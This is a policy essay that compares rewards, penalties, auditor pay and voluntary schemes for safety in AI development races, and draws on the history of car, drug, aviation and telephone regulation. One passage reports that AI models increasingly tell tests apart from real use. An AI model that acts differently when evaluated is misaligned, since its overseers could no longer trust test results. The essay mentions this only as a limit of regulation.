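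Rewards do better than penalties in one part of the middle range. Suppose the risk is 75%. A "rewarder" is a safe developer that gives up 1.5 steps per round to speed up a safe rival by 3 steps. The table applies the model's formulas to this case.

| Average earnings per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival | Against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
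| Unsafe developer | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| Rewarder | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

Without rewarders, the safe developers that help other safe developers, unsafe work spreads because a safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe rival. Two rewarders paired with each other earn enough that they can displace unsafe developers. Ordinary safe developers then displace the rewarders by accepting help without giving any. Unsafe work can then return, but Han and colleagues found less of it with this reward than with a penalty of the same strength and cost, because the reward makes ordinary safe development so profitable that it spreads faster than unsafe work can come back.

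This result holds only when a reward slows the giver a lot and speeds up the rival that receives it by much more. Elsewhere in the middle range, penalties do at least as well. A penalty can reduce unsafe work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target, whereas a reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver.

### When the risk is low

Penalties can make safe development spread even when developers would earn more by taking the risk. At a risk of 20%, for example, two unsafe developers earn 62 each per round, while two safe ones earn 51 each. Suppose a safe developer can cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while its own speed falls only from 1 to 0.7. The safe developer will then win the race, and others will copy it. Rewards don't have this effect, because safe developers that give no rewards displace those that do, and are then displaced by unsafe developers.

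Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology will be. They prefer penalties when a high risk is clear early on, as it may be with a new aircraft.

I think this is a weak argument for being lenient with frontier developers, because the model includes only what developers earn. At a 20% risk, unsafe work stops being the better choice for society if a disaster also does more than about 7,100 in harm to outsiders, or 71% of the prize. A catastrophe could easily do more harm than that, and the failure of rewards to discourage unsafe work at low risk would then be a defect.

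### How to pay an auditor

A government that wants auditors to find unsafe work might pay them for each case they find. Bova and his co-authors (2024), in *Both eyes open*, explain why this can fail. They add auditors to the same race. A thorough auditor spends 1 more than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a lax auditor catches none. The government can't tell them apart, but the companies can, and they may learn to take precautions only when their auditor is thorough. If they do, a payment of 1.2 has these effects:

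| How the government pays | Thorough auditor's profit | Lax auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A fee that the auditor loses if it misses unsafe work | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a flat fee, a lax auditor ends up 1 unit better off than a thorough one because it avoids the extra cost of thorough work. A bounty pays a thorough auditor nothing, because companies behave well under its scrutiny and leave it no violations to catch. Of the three, only a fee that the auditor can lose makes thorough work more profitable, and that fee must be larger than the extra cost of the work. Adding bounties doesn't help, and the auditing system broke down when they made up 20% of the incentive.

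In this model, a detection rate of about 60% works best if a company that gets caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Lower rates require harsher penalties. Higher rates, or overly generous fees, lead auditors to stop risks that are worth taking under the model's assumptions. With a fee of 1.2, auditors lose money on thorough auditing if companies stay unsafe regardless, so they give it up. By the paper's formulas, a fee above about 2.8 would keep them doing it. But Bova and his co-authors find that if the harm to outsiders is as large as 20% of the benefit of getting new AI sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern and larger fees are justified.

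A generous fee also helps when the government doesn't discover everything that auditors miss. The government can take a fee back only if it discovers what the auditor missed. The paper assumes that it always does, but if it sometimes doesn't, a lax auditor may keep its fee. In the table's example, a fee of 1.2 favours thorough auditors only if the government discovers more than 83% of what lax auditors miss. With a fee of 3, it needs to discover only a third.

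Two other findings are less encouraging. The scheme works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A company competing for a very large prize could also secretly reward an auditor with more than the government pays.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

A penalty can also fail because it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. The developer works on the model's safety and performance first, then the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company's version, with strict penalties for falling short.

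In one example, the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety in the final product adds 1 to revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the results for safety alone.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
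| The final product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| The developer's model must reach 0.5 and the final product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum of 0.45 lowers the final product's safety from 0.5, the level it reaches without a rule, to 0.45. The rule guarantees that the specialist will bring the product up to the minimum, even if the developer has done no safety work on the model. The developer therefore does none and still collects half the revenue. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the final product less safe than it would be without a rule.

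A rule that covers only the developer doesn't backfire. Suitable minimums for both companies can even raise the profits of both, as the last row shows. Without a rule, each company receives only half the revenue that its safety work brings in, so each does too little. With the rule, each can count on the other to do its share.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs have this general form and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The second condition limits how far the result applies to catastrophes. If customers pay nothing for protection against a rare disaster, companies may do no work on preventing it without a rule, which leaves no work for a weak rule to reduce. Backfiring is a more realistic worry for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice. The analysis also includes only one developer, whereas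 a real specialist could switch to a competitor with a safer model.

### Joining a scheme and cheating on it

Developers can also choose whether to accept a rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, models a race in which two developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it. A developer that then breaks it faces a penalty, but one that never promised can be unsafe without punishment.

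Joining is attractive because members are careful only with other members. At a risk of 60%, leaving aside any cost of joining, two members earn 51 each per round. If a developer stays out, its rivals race unsafely too, and it earns 31. A member would earn 61 by cheating on a careful partner, so the scheme still needs a penalty. At a risk of 20%, developers earn 62 by staying out, so they have no reason to join and the penalty doesn't deter them. But they also stay out if most of the harm would fall on other people, because the scheme gives them no reason to count that harm.

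Penalties can discourage honest developers from joining as well, because regulators make mistakes. Suppose that following a scheme's rules costs a developer $500 million and that membership is worth $600 million, through government contracts, legal protection and its rivals' restraint. With K for the cost of following the rules, M for the value of membership, p for the chance that a cheat pays a fine and q for the chance that an honest member does, the fine F has to satisfy

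K/(p − q) < F < (M − K)/q

Below the first limit, cheating pays better than following the rules. Above the second, an honest developer would rather stay out.

| Cheats fined | Honest members fined by mistake | Fine needed to stop cheating | Fine at which honest developers stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $3.3bn | $2bn |
| 50% | 5% | $1.1bn | $2bn |
| 20% | 2% | $2.8bn | $5bn |

In the first row, no fine works. Better detection solves this by lowering the fine needed to stop cheating, and it doesn't put off honest developers unless it also leads to more mistakes or exposes their secrets. Fewer mistakes would both lower the fine needed and raise the fine honest developers would accept. Making membership more valuable would also raise the fine they would accept.

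A developer may also worry that it won't be able to afford to keep its promise. Anthropic pledged to pause and later dropped the pledge. It might never have made the pledge if breaking it had carried a multibillion-dollar fine.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has tested these models on frontier developers. The laboratory race described earlier used the same speeds and payoffs per round as Han's model, but it did not test rewards or penalties. Frontier developers are a few large companies with their own forecasts and lawyers, and they may not learn by copying whoever earned most.

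Another assumption of the models is that a penalty stays in place once a government sets it. But a large developer can lobby to weaken the penalty or threaten to withdraw a product that voters use. The same influence could make a reward too generous, which taxpayers may be less likely to notice than a weak fine.

Competition from foreign developers strengthens the case for rewards, because a subsidy for safety research need not slow domestic developers down. But a reward large enough to make a developer delay its work would help foreign rivals as much as a penalty that caused the same delay.

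All the models assume that companies or regulators can recognise safety. Today's safety tests are poor, so regulators would sometimes fine honest companies and reward careless ones. A mistaken reward wastes money and may give a dangerous AI system a good reputation, but it won't drive an honest developer out of the scheme, as a mistaken fine could.

### Rewards for joining and penalties for breach

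The models support combining rewards and penalties, as long as developers receive most of the reward for keeping the rules rather than for signing up. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulated firms that could agree to adopt different technologies instead of competing with the same one. An institution divided a fixed budget between paying firms to join the agreement and enforcing it. In one of the two games simulated, rewards for compliance became less effective as more of the budget went to payments for joining, and had almost no effect once those payments took up most of it.

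Ogbo and colleagues also found that rewards for compliance worked better than penalties at every budget they tried. But they assumed that penalizing an offender costs the institution as much as it costs the offender. Fines raise money, and a fine that deters everyone costs little beyond the inspections. For AI, a government could therefore spend most of its budget on benefits for compliant members and on better detection, and keep a moderate fine for those that cheat. Auditors should lose their fees if they miss serious problems, and the rules should cover developers of general-purpose models as well as the companies that build on them.

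An opt-in scheme of this kind suits dangers that fall mainly on the developers themselves. If outsiders would bear most of the harm, a government has to add to the benefits of membership, perhaps by reserving public contracts and legal protection for members. If a reckless developer still won't join, the remaining option is to make the rules compulsory.

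## What have governments got from industries they regulated for public benefit?

Governments have long imposed safety rules on makers of cars, medicines and aircraft. For much of the twentieth century, American regulators also let one company run most of the telephone system in return for control over its prices. The public got safer products and a telephone in nearly every home, but also faced added costs, delays and sometimes rules that protected the industry.

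### Cars

In 1956, Ford advertised a set of safety features called Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9. Ford gained no advantage from the campaign and scaled it back. Arbel repeats Henry Ford II's reported complaint that his executive Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." One campaign is weak evidence that drivers didn't care about safety, because Fords and Chevrolets also differed in engines and styling.

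Three years later, Volvo began fitting the three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest, and let its competitors copy the design. Arbel argues that this benefited Volvo by making it famous for safety. But American carmakers generally didn't make the three-point belt standard until 1968, when a federal rule took effect under a 1966 law in which Congress let a federal agency set minimum safety standards for every new car.

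In 1966, about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2024, the figure was about 1.2. The 1966 safety law doesn't account for the whole fall, because the death rate was already falling before it passed. The rate fell by about 3.3% a year from 1921, when it was about 24, to 1966, and by 2.6% a year after that. Better roads and hospitals helped in both periods. But in the early 1960s, just before the law passed, the rate had stopped falling and risen slightly.

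Studies of particular devices are more informative than the trend. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets the standards, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 614,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. The total includes devices that carmakers introduced voluntarily, and the agency was partly judging its own work. In an earlier study, it found that its standards had added about $839 to the cost of an average car built in 2001.

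The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel protected take more risks. He found that car safety standards had saved people inside cars, but that more deaths among pedestrians and others had cancelled out the gain. Later research mostly found a much smaller offsetting effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, studied seat belt laws in American states and found that they saved lives without making people drive more dangerously.

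Putting a seat belt in every car did little while most people didn't wear it. In 1983, only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore one. Most states then made wearing a belt compulsory, and use rose to about half by 1990 and about 90% in recent years. A company invented the best belt and gave the design away, but most of the lives it saved were saved after governments required carmakers to fit it and drivers to wear it.

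The worst failure of car regulation was delay. The US car safety agency first proposed requiring automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about safety rules to President Nixon, whose hidden microphones recorded the meeting. His administration then postponed the requirement. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

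### Medicines

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. Under the original law, a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object in time. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey began asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative, and kept it off the American market. Elsewhere, it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

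The old law had been enough to stop thalidomide, so the case for the new law depends on other evidence. The FDA asked experts to review the drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had ruled on almost 3,300 products and found about a third of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had probably taken them instead of a better treatment.

The law led to fewer new drugs. Peltzman found in 1973 that companies had introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the law for the whole drop. He also argued that the law brought patients little benefit, because doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that didn't work. He estimated that it hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would.

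Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on old ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the law, the law accounts for a further halving in the United States, which is a large effect but smaller than Peltzman claimed.

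Officials also have an incentive to be too slow. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims and their families can blame the agency in front of Congress, but patients who die while it delays a good one usually never know that the drug could have saved them. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and decisions have become much faster. The fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on drug applications, which makes the agency dependent on the companies it regulates.

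### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before an airline can use it. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion hours of flight. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test directly, so engineers calculate the risk from how often each part fails and what happens when it does. The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years.

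Regulators also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing instruction and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington, but United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood the same kind of instruction and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the US government set up a system in which pilots report such incidents to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports.

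Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation explain part of this 39-fold improvement. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, because everyone notices them.

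The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out many checks on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of them itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

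Airbus had begun selling a more efficient jet, and Boeing wanted to offer a competing one that 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a reason to play down MCAS, a new program that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know about the change.

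Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their flight-control software received wrong sensor data, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It told pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion, while the criminal penalty was $244 million. Boeing already had an enormous financial interest in avoiding a crash, but that was not enough to make it build a safe aircraft under competitive pressure.

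### Telephones

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) ran the Bell System, which included most local telephone companies, the long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. A 1921 law made it easier for AT&T to buy its competitors, and regulators controlled its prices. AT&T's president Theodore Vail had promised "universal service" years earlier. He meant one connected network, but the phrase came to mean a telephone every household could afford. High long-distance prices helped pay for cheap local service.

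About 35% of American homes had a telephone in 1920 and more than 90% in 1970. The regulated telephone monopoly was only one reason for this growth. Small competitors had spread telephones rapidly through rural areas before 1913, and incomes rose greatly between 1920 and 1970. Television reached almost 90% of homes by the end of the 1950s without a monopoly, although televisions didn't need a wire to each house.

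This arrangement left the public with less competition. By 1956, AT&T controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones, and bought nearly all its equipment from Western Electric. The government had sued in 1949 to separate the two companies, but the Department of Defense lobbied to keep them together. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and to stay out of other industries.

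Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by comparing how often other companies' patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that Bell didn't own. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. The exact size is uncertain, because another version of the study reports an overall rise of 7%. Citations are also an imperfect sign that an invention was useful.

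None of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues explain that AT&T's local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made, so a competitor could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer later found that companies outside the old Bell System then drove a 19% rise in American telecommunications patents.

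This history weakens one argument for letting a few companies lead AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that a responsible monopolist might be safer than breakneck competition, and that safety researchers expect a few developers to be easier to monitor. But the government took 35 years to change AT&T's behaviour, even though the company may have been easy to monitor.

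### Whose interests did the regulators serve?

In 1971, the economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The reason is that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake. Suppose a rule earns five AI developers an extra $200 million a year each, and the $1 billion total comes from 130 million households, at about $8 per household. The developers will readily pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while the households will probably never hear of it. Stigler thought that, apart from money, the most valuable favour a government can do an industry is to keep out new competitors.

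The telephone industry fits his theory best. The Federal Communications Commission even sided with AT&T against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that others in the room couldn't overhear. A court overruled the commission in 1956.

Aviation had both economic and safety regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes from 1938, and for 40 years it admitted no new airlines to the major long-distance routes. Congress ended those controls in 1978 and closed the board a few years later, but it kept the safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. Stigler's prediction that regulation would mainly benefit the regulated industry largely fits the board but mostly doesn't fit the safety regulator.

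The theory does not explain well why the car and drug laws were passed. Carmakers opposed federal standards until they could no longer prevent them. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies because of their prices and wanted to weaken their patents. The companies defeated that part of his plan but had to accept a requirement to prove that their drugs worked. Peltzman, a student of Stigler's, later revised the theory to allow for politicians who need voters as well as companies. When a scandal such as thalidomide makes voters pay attention for a while, companies lose.

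Companies can win concessions from regulators later, when the public has stopped paying attention. Ford's executives got the delay they wanted in a private meeting. An FDA official who oversaw the approval of the painkiller OxyContin in 1995 later went to work for its manufacturer. In the MAX case, Boeing had influence without needing favours or job offers, because the FAA relied on its greater knowledge of the aircraft. An AI regulator would depend even more heavily on developers' knowledge.

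These cases suggest caution about giving an AI regulator the power to decide who may compete. Requiring a licence to train dangerous models would give it some of that power. The risk of capture would be smaller if the licence depended on published safety requirements that any newcomer could meet, and if the regulator had no say over prices or the number of companies.

### How frontier AI differs

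| | How visible and frequent is the harm? | Do tests predict it? | How fast does the product change? | Are rivals beyond the regulator's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Very, with about 39,000 US road deaths in 2024 | Fairly well | Every few years | No, if they want to sell in the country |
| Medicines | Common side effects are, rare ones are not | Fairly well, except for rare side effects | An approved drug stays the same | No, if they want to sell in the country |
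| Aircraft | Crashes are rare but obvious, and near misses are common | Well, if engineers foresee the failure | Over decades | Mostly not, because of international agreements |
| Telephones | Bad service is obvious every day | Well | Slowly under the monopoly | No |
| Frontier AI | Small harms are common, but a catastrophe would have no precedent | Poorly | Within months or weeks | Yes, and their accidents could cross borders |

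Regulators can soon tell from death statistics whether a car safety rule works, because one that prevents 5% of road deaths saves about 2,000 people a year. But a rule that halved a 1% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe would raise the chance of ten years without one only from 90% to 95%. Ten such years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked.

Reports of near misses could partly fill this gap, as they do in aviation. Every developer should hear in detail about events like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. NASA can keep pilots anonymous by removing their names from reports because there are many thousands of pilots, but this would do little to hide an AI developer when only a handful of companies could have written the report. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to rely more on protecting the employee or company from punishment. Aviation limits that protection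 to unintentional violations that didn't cause an accident, which seems a sensible limit for AI too.

AI models are harder to test than drugs. A pill acts the same way in a trial as it does after it goes on sale, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may not predict how they behave later. Even in aviation, Boeing got the calculations for MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, wrong because it assumed that pilots would react faster and more correctly than they did.

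A five-year review would also make no sense for a product that developers replace within months. Another FAA method fits better. Once the agency has approved a manufacturer's system for building an aircraft and checking its quality, it doesn't have to examine each new aircraft from scratch. An AI regulator could approve a developer's methods for training and testing models, inspect them often, and require a new approval only when the methods or the dangers change substantially. The MAX is a warning that such a regulator needs enough experts to notice when a developer has left something out.

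Foreign competitors are the largest difference between AI and these industries. German regulators let a company sell thalidomide, but the FDA could still protect American children from it. An AI system trained abroad could help start a pandemic anywhere, whatever rules American developers follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but points out that this is much harder beyond one state's borders. It adds that racing makes it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on safety research.

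Countries recognise one another's aviation certificates if they meet international minimum standards. When the FAA judges that a country supervises its airlines badly, it stops those airlines from adding flights to the United States. Access to a rich market is a strong incentive for an airline, but it would be a weaker one for an AI developer that sells mostly at home or gives its models away, and it couldn't stop a government from building a model for its own army.

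### A public developer

Governments can also build AI themselves. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public developer can improve welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, it does so by offering a safer route to advanced AI and by encouraging private developers to be more careful.

Adding a public AI developer can lower or raise the risk of a disaster, depending on how private developers react. Suppose private developers are certain to build a powerful AI system that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A public developer then enters and finishes first one time in five, with a system that has only a 2% chance of causing one. If the private developers don't react, the overall risk falls to 16.4%. If they become more careful and their risk falls to 15%, the overall risk is 12.4%. But if they hurry to beat the new competitor and their risk rises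 to 25%, the overall risk is 20.4%, higher than the original 20%.

The public developer would need talent and computing power close to those of the leading companies to win one time in five, and these would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government controlling it would also have to keep putting safety first, which it might not do if it feared falling behind a military rival.

UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach, but the comparison is loose. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods, in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 15 trillion fragments of text. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per fragment. That is roughly a sixteenth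 of California's threshold for a frontier model. Apertus gives researchers and public services a model they can inspect and use freely, but it can't lead frontier development or put much pressure on the developers that might.

California's 2025 law setting AI safety rules also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster with a similar purpose. The law calls for a group of experts to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report by January 2027, but even this planning depends on funding from the legislature. If California builds the cluster, university researchers could test models and study safety without asking a company for chips.

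### Giving the public a share of the profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose the clause covers 20% of annual profit above 1% of the world's economic output (about $1.2 trillion). A company with $500 billion in profit would owe nothing, while one with $3 trillion would owe $360 billion. Signing costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay. But the promise would be hard to enforce against a company rich enough to hire the best lawyers and influence governments.

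*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and finds that companies would benefit from joining in many situations. The effect on safety depends on what the companies care about. In the race between two evenly matched teams that had a 50% chance of disaster, both teams might promise to give half of the prize to the public. If each cares only about its own money, the risk stays at 50%, because the promise halves both what a team gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster. If each values a dollar for the public half as much as a dollar of its own, the risk falls to 25%, because a rival's victory would still fund something the team cares about and a disaster would not.

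A government stake in a company would work much the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion. That is a one-time sum of about $125 per American, and giving up the stake wouldn't give OpenAI any reason to slow down.

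Giving the US government a 5% stake would also benefit OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that observers saw the offer as an attempt to get closer to an administration that had recently asked the company to delay a model. If delaying another model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the government would lose about $430 million on its shares. It would therefore have a financial reason not to ask for a delay, so regulatory capture would not require lobbying.

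The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it has a financial interest in AI companies' success even if it owns no shares. It collects that tax whichever company succeeds, but a stake in one developer would give it a reason to favour that developer. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Altman's plan for equal contributions would avoid the favouritism, but the government would still be tempted to regulate the whole industry leniently. Anthropic has suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on AI companies, which would share the money without making the government a shareholder.

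Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would move half of the leading AI companies' shares into a public fund and give the government board seats and votes, Quartz reports. David Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The votes would matter more for safety than the money. A government with enough control over every developer could make them all slow down together, which in Gan's model cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. But it would also own the companies it was supposed to regulate, and could just as easily order them to speed up.

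No such deal had gone through by late 2026. Creating a fund would probably take an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. CBS News's list of government holdings includes a steelmaker, chipmakers and mining companies, but no frontier developer. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in the two companies, he said "I might".

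One existing deal gives the government some control over a company without a stake in its profits. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some decisions, such as closing plants, without owning ordinary shares. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a dangerous training run or release without the government losing money. Congress would have to define the grounds for a veto. Otherwise, officials could use it to punish a company for its politics, as a judge found the Department of War had punished Anthropic.
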